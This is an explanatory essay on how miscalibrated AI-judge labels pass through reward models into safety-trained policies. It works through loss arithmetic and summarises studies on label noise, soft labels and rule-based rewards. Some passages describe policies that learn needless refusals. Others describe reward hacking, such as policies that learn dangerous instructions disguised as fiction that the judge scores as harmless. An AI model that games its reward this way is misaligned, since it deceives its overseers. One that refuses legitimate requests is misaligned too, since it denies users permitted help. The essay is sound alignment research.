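A judge's labels usually reach the policy through a reward model. Some kinds of labelling error grow on the way, and others mostly disappear. Much of this follows from the loss function, and the few experiments are easier to interpret once the mathematics is understood.

### From a label to a reward gap

Take one pair of responses with label p, the judge's probability that response A is the less harmful one. Let Δ be the reward gap, r_A − r_B, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) be the Bradley-Terry probability that belongs to it. The slope of the log loss with respect to Δ is

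σ(Δ) − p

While σ(Δ) is below p, the slope is negative and training widens the gap. When σ(Δ) is above p, training narrows it. The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, so the best reward gap is the logit of the label:

Δ = log(p/(1−p))

Suppose the true probability that A is less harmful is 0.7. The table shows the best gap for four labels this pair might get. The last column gives the policy's probability of producing A rather than B after training, assuming it started at 0.5 and the KL penalty weight β is 0.5.

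| Source of the label | Label | Best reward gap | Policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judge | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Judge whose logits are 2.7 times too large | 0.91 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Clamping to between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Hard label | 1 | None | Approaches 1 |

A factor of 2.7 is not extreme. It was the smallest temperature that Hu fitted to six general-purpose models.

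With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the final gap depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The gap would be the same whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure.

### Soft, sampled and rounded labels

Hard labels don't always cause this problem. It depends on how the developer makes them.

Suppose 100 pairs look alike to the reward model, and a calibrated judge gives A a probability of 0.7 in each. The developer could train on 0.7 every time, or randomly label each pair 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The random labels would be about 70 ones and 30 zeros, and the gap that minimises the total loss is log(70/30), which is 0.85 again. The two methods agree because the loss is linear in the label, so its average over random labels equals the loss at the average label. Li, Li and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they train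 a judge on one vote per prompt.

Rounding is different. All 100 labels become 1, the 30 dissenting labels are gone, and the best gap is infinite.

Sampled labels are noisier than soft ones. With 100 pairs, the number of ones typically falls between 65 and 75, which corresponds to gaps between 0.62 and 1.10. With 10,000 pairs, the range of gaps shrinks to 0.83–0.87. Sampled labels are also risky if the developer trains on the same pairs many times, because a large reward model can memorise which pairs got a 1 and widen the gap on each of them without limit. Soft labels avoid this because the best gap for each pair is finite, even if the model memorises the pair.

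Developers sometimes choose between these options without noticing when they set the sampling temperature for the judge's written verdict. A temperature of 0 produces rounded labels, and a temperature of 1 produces labels sampled from the judge's token probabilities. At 0.7, the average label for these pairs is 0.77 and the best gap is 1.21. None of these settings corrects the judge's confidence, so labels sampled from an overconfident 0.91 still lead to a gap of 2.29.

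### Overconfidence by the same factor everywhere

Suppose every logit from the judge is T times too large. If the reward model fits the labels well, every reward gap is T times too large too, and the order of the responses stays the same. The ideal policy after reinforcement learning then gives a response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·e^(T·r(y)/β) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/(β/T))

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward that calibrated labels would have produced. Multiplying the rewards by T has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by T. A β of 0.5 acts like 0.19 when T is 2.7.

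This error is fairly benign as long as harmlessness is the only reward. A developer who adjusts β until the policy's responses look reasonable will probably settle near 1.35 and get the policy that calibrated labels would have given at β = 0.5. Some algorithms remove the factor automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Its usual form divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any factor common to them.

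Miscalibration matters much more when the developer adds a reward for helpfulness. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Response A refuses and response B explains. The true probability that A is less harmful is 0.7, and B's helpfulness reward is 1.5 higher. With calibrated labels, A's harmlessness reward is 0.85 higher than B's, so B's total reward is 0.65 higher. With the overconfident labels, A's harmlessness reward is 2.29 higher, so A's total reward is 0.79 higher. The policy learns to refuse a reasonable question, although the judge ranked the two responses correctly on harm.

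With a helpfulness gap of 1.5, the refusal should get the higher total reward only if it is at least 82% likely to be the less harmful response. When T is 2.7, a 64% likelihood is enough. Changing β can't fix this, because β applies to the sum of the two rewards. The developer has to divide the harmlessness reward by T or correct the labels before training.

Underconfident labels instead give harmlessness too little weight against helpfulness. If the developer clamps every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, the harmlessness gap for a single pair can't exceed 0.41, so a helpfulness advantage of 1.5 outweighs it even when the more helpful response is almost certainly the more harmful one. This calculation doesn't apply to Constitutional AI, because Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds of comparison rather than adding two separate gaps. Their clamped labels gave a slightly more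 harmless policy.

### Errors that differ between topics

A single scaling factor can't correct a judge whose overconfidence varies by topic. Suppose the judge is well calibrated on fraud, but its logits are five times too large on medicines. The developer measures the average error and divides every harmlessness gap by 2.7.

For a fraud question where the refusal is 95% likely to be less harmful, the gap should be 2.94 and is now 1.09. For a medicine question where that probability is 70%, the gap should be 0.85 and is now 1.57. If the helpful answer has an advantage of 1.5 in both cases, the policy learns to help with the fraud and refuse the medicine question. Both outcomes are wrong, yet the developer's overall calibration figure may look fine.

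Errors tied to a feature of the response do even more damage, because they can change the order of two responses to the same prompt. If a judge adds 2 to the logit of any response that opens with an apology, a response that should score 0.85 below one without an apology will score 1.15 above it. Training then rewards the more harmful response, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant won't correct the order.

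*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this problem in which some labels are wrong. The study took hard labels for single responses, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the others at rates that varied from response to response. It then compared a correction that assumes the same flip rate for all responses with one that estimates the rates for each response.

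Let μ be the chance that a true 1 appears in the data as a 0, and ν the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1. The correction replaces the recorded label y with

(y − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they average to the true label. A response whose true label is 1 gets 1.17 nine times in ten and −0.5 once, for an average of 1, and a response whose true label is 0 gets an average of 0. A small network estimates μ and ν by adjusting them until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of responses with similar content.

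The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the reward models explained. PKU-SafeRLHF contains human ratings of how severe the harm in a response is, and HelpSteer contains ratings of helpfulness.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 | −0.187 |
| One flip rate for all responses | 0.689 | 0.100 |
| Separate flip rates for each response | 0.803 | 0.343 |

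On the safety data, the single rate achieved about a quarter of the improvement. The better reward models also led to safer policies. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's safety score on the HarmBench attacks was 0.794 with the full correction and 0.665 with no correction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.696 with the full correction and 0.522 with none.

Pan and colleagues simulated the noise by flipping whole labels instead of distorting probabilities. A real judge's errors may be harder to estimate from a small clean sample, particularly if they depend on subtle features of the wording. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above and is a reason to measure calibration by topic before trusting one correction for all topics.

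### Random errors

A reward model fits thousands of labels with the same parameters, so errors that are unrelated to the content partly cancel. If a judge randomly gives 0.5 to half of a set of similar pairs and 0.9 to the other half, the reward model learns the average, 0.7.

Errors cancel completely only when they average to zero on the probability scale, and errors from random flips don't. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, a true 0.7 becomes 0.62 on average and its reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. A true 0.99 becomes 0.79 and its gap shrinks from 4.6 to 1.35. The responses stay in the right order, but the clearest cases lose most of their advantage, which again matters once the harmlessness reward has to compete with a helpfulness reward.

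The results in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) indicate roughly how much a second model can smooth out miscalibration in the labels it is trained on. Wang, Deng and Yang had GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, score texts for qualities such as politeness and hate speech and state its confidence in each score. They turned each answer into a soft label by assigning the stated confidence to the chosen score and spreading the remainder over the other scores. They then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on these labels.

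BERT was better calibrated than GPT-5-nano, the model that labelled its training data. Its average ECE over nine measures was 0.228, against 0.403 for GPT-5-nano. On hate speech, the measure closest to harm, ECE fell from 0.659 to 0.468. Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging out random variation in the labels, although a small model that can't fit its labels closely will also be less confident for that reason alone. An ECE of 0.468 is still very poor, and training a second model on the labels doesn't remove overconfidence that they all share.

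Real judges' errors aren't spread evenly either. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B choose between summaries that human annotators had already compared, recording how sure they were. The judge was less accurate on the pairs the annotators had found difficult. Calibrated soft labels would limit the effect of these errors, because a difficult pair would get a label near 0.5 and a small reward gap. Hard labels give a guess on a difficult pair the same weight as an obvious verdict.

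Lin and colleagues kept the hard labels and changed the order of the training pairs. They trained their reward models first on easy pairs, made by instructing a model to write one good and one bad response, and last on pairs of ordinary responses labelled by the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's response to the base model's on harmlessness.

| Base model | Ordinary AI feedback | Easy pairs first | Same pairs, hard first |
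|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88% | 93% | 80% |

The last two columns use the same data, so the order alone made a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. The improvement over ordinary AI feedback could also come from the new method's labels, since the judge labelled only a quarter of the pairs. When the researchers used only judge-labelled pairs and sorted them from easy to hard during training, Gemma reached 90% and LLaMA 89%. They didn't test soft labels, so we don't know whether a calibrated judge would make the sorting unnecessary.

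### Harm probabilities used directly as rewards

If the developer skips the reward model and uses 1 − p as the reward, where p is a calibrated judge's probability that the response is harmful, the average reward equals the expected share of harmless responses. Raising the reward then means producing fewer harmful responses, but only while the judge stays calibrated on the policy's current responses.

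Overconfidence has a different effect here than in a Bradley-Terry model because the reward is the probability, not its logit. The table shows the effect when the judge's logits are 2.7 times too large.

| True chance of harm | Correct reward | Judge's p | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

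The reward starts to resemble a hard cutoff at 0.5. Raising the chance of harm from 3% to 20% should lower the reward by 0.17, but it lowers it by only 0.02. If the riskier response gets an extra 0.1 for helpfulness, it now receives the higher total reward when it should receive the lower one. Overconfidence caused needless refusals in the pairwise example. Here it penalizes moderate risks too lightly, so the policy takes too many of them, and it penalizes responses above 0.5 too heavily.

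No published experiment appears to train policies on harmlessness labels that differ only in their calibration. In the closest experiment, which is about mathematics, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO and varied only the reward. They compared the probability of a correct answer from their trained judge with the token probability from the 27-billion-parameter model the judge was built on. They fitted a correction to each on the same labelled answers. For comparison, they also trained with rewards from the answer key and with random rewards, and tested each policy on the MATH500 problems.

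| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Token probability | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Trained judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error came with a gain of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), which could easily be chance. The trained judge was also slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that better calibration was the cause.

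The small difference isn't very surprising. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if a judge underestimates every answer to a problem by the same amount, the error cancels. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could make little difference there.

Calibration probably mattered more when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. Their judge was overconfident on these problems. Wrong answers earned an average reward of 0.41 and right ones 0.73, a difference of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. The policy trained on this reward gained 1.9 points, while the one trained with the answer key gained 3.1. But the reward also included partial credit for correct steps, which deliberately raised the scores of wrong answers, and the difference between the two policies could again be due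 to chance.

A proper test for harm would be easy to design. A developer could take one judge, multiply its logits by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and train a policy on each set of labels. The ranking would be identical in all four sets. The developer would need to tune β separately for each set, because otherwise the experiment would mostly measure the strength of the penalty.

### Soft against hard labels in practice

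The best-known evidence for soft labels is the remark in Constitutional AI that they work better than hard ones, but the paper gives no numbers. It lists soft labels among several strategies that seemed, from reading the responses, to improve quality and diversity. Good calibration may explain the result, but soft labels would have kept the reward gaps finite even if calibration had been mediocre.

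Lee, Phatale and colleagues got a higher harmless rate from AI feedback than from human feedback, but this result doesn't show whether soft labels helped. The AI labels were soft and the human labels were hard, so the comparison changed both the labeller and the type of label. The researchers never trained a policy on rounded versions of the same AI labels.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* does include that comparison. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the judge was PaLM 2-L, the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2-XS, and the hard labels were the judge's own soft labels after rounding. The experiments use DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs. Let h be β times the change in the policy's log-odds of A over B since the start of training. It plays the part of the reward gap. For a pair in which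 the judge prefers A with probability p, the three losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(h)
- Conservative DPO (cDPO): −p·log σ(h) − (1−p)·log(1 − σ(h))
- Geometric DPO (GDPO): −log σ((2p−1)·h)

DPO does not use p and widens the gap without limit. cDPO uses the usual log loss on a soft label, so its loss is lowest when the gap equals the logit of p. GDPO uses p as a weight. A pair with p = 0.5 has no influence, and a pair with p = 0.7 has a weight of 0.4, but the loss still falls as long as the gap widens. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider when p is 0.7.

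| Current gap | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2.29 | 0.09 | −0.21 | 0.11 |

The two soft-label losses start out identical. At 0.85 cDPO stops, and beyond that it pulls the gap back, while GDPO keeps going.

On about 1,600 harmlessness prompts, the DPO policy's response beat PaLM 2-L's own response 75.4% of the time, up from 62.8% before preference training. Using soft labels as targets (cDPO) brought no benefit, at 75.0%, while using them as weights (GDPO) raised the rate modestly, to 77.7%. With losses based on squared error, the rates were 80.4% for hard labels, 81.9% for soft targets and 87.2% for soft weights.

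PaLM 2-L judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so the win rates measure how well each policy learned to satisfy this judge. If the judge favours apologies, a policy that apologises more will score higher without being any safer. Most labels on the original pairs were between 0.95 and 1, where soft and rounded labels are nearly the same, so the researchers had also built new pairs to get more labels in the middle of the range.

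Despite cDPO's poor results, using calibrated labels as soft targets may be the better choice in a pipeline with a separate reward model, whose purpose is to predict preferences. On a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, the researchers tested how well each trained model predicted which of two plans the judge would prefer. cDPO predicted best on average. DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data but on only 61.6% of pairs that included a plan by GPT-4. After training the reward model, the developer can use β to control how far the policy moves.

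### How training finds the judge's mistakes

All of this assumes the judge's errors stay as common as they were in the labelled data. Reinforcement learning changes that by making high-reward responses more frequent, including those whose reward is mistakenly high.

Suppose a judge gives a harm probability of 0.01 to a large set of responses. Of these, 99% are refusals, and 1% are working instructions for something dangerous, written as a scene in a novel. The judge is perfectly calibrated on this set. But the disguised instructions are more useful to the person asking, so their helpfulness reward is 1.5 higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies their odds relative to the refusals by e^3, or about 20, which raises their share from 1% to 17%. With β = 0.3, their share rises to 60%. The judge still gives every response a harm probability of 0.01, so it is no longer calibrated.

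Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes it as exploiting loopholes in the reward instead of actually improving, and presents the KL penalty as the usual restraint. Overconfident labels weaken that restraint. If the reward model overrates some type of response by 1, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of that type by 7. If the judge's logits are also 2.7 times too large, the error becomes 2.7, which multiplies the odds by more than 200. This is the main reason to take uniform overconfidence seriously even if it only changes the reward's scale, at least for a developer who doesn't retune β.

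Even with soft labels, Bai and colleagues found that their models could be over-trained until they responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Kind phrases are probably a good sign in ordinary responses, so the reward model had some reason to score them highly, and training then made the policy overuse them. The researchers rewrote some of their principles to discourage accusatory responses, which seemed to help. They also noted that reward models become less calibrated at high scores, which a policy reaches as training goes on.

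It doesn't always happen quickly. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's real accuracy for all 100 training steps. Mathematics may be an easier case, because a wrong answer is hard to disguise, and 100 steps is a short run. Harm is a harder case, because attacks can push a judge's accuracy towards chance, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a judge only for comparison and takes its training labels from a checked set of rules.

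### Fitting weights to the judge's probabilities

OpenAI has used a design that depends less on the judge's probabilities being right. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, don't ask the judge how harmful a response is. They ask it narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response contains a short apology, whether it refuses, or whether it criticises the user. The probability of "yes" becomes a feature φ. There are about 20 features for each type of request, and the total reward is

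R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The researchers fit the weights on synthetic responses whose correct order they know in advance. For a request that the model should decline, they generate one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response that complies. For every pair in which a should rank above b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

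If the ideal refusal has a total reward of 2.0 and a preachy one has 1.4, the loss is 0.4. Once the difference in reward reaches 1, the loss is 0 and that pair stops affecting the weights, so the difference doesn't grow without limit as it does with hard labels and log loss.

The fit also corrects for some miscalibration. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when the answer is yes and 0.4 when it is no, the feature changes by only 0.2, so it needs a weight of 5 to produce the gap of 1 that a fully confident judge would produce with a weight of 1. The fit also includes the helpfulness reward, so it directly sets the balance between the two rewards, which uniform overconfidence upsets in the ordinary pipeline. However, a fixed weight can't correct an error that varies by topic, and if the judge fails to detect a disguised violation, the weighted sum won't reflect it either.

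People familiar with the policy evaluated the trained models. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the other two and is high only if both are high.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy was a little less safe than the one trained on human labels, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. The method needed people to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the judge's prompts.

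The human-labelled version had at first done much worse, refusing every harmless request in the evaluation. The training data had too few pairs in which a refusal of a harmless request ranked low, so the reward model never learned to score such refusals low. Calibrating a judge wouldn't have fixed this, because the labels themselves weren't the cause.

Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. As the judge improved, the trained policy's safety hardly changed, but needless refusals became less common. The experiment varied accuracy and calibration together, so it can't separate their effects. The results suggest that a developer who measures only the policy's safety could miss most of the harm from a poor judge.
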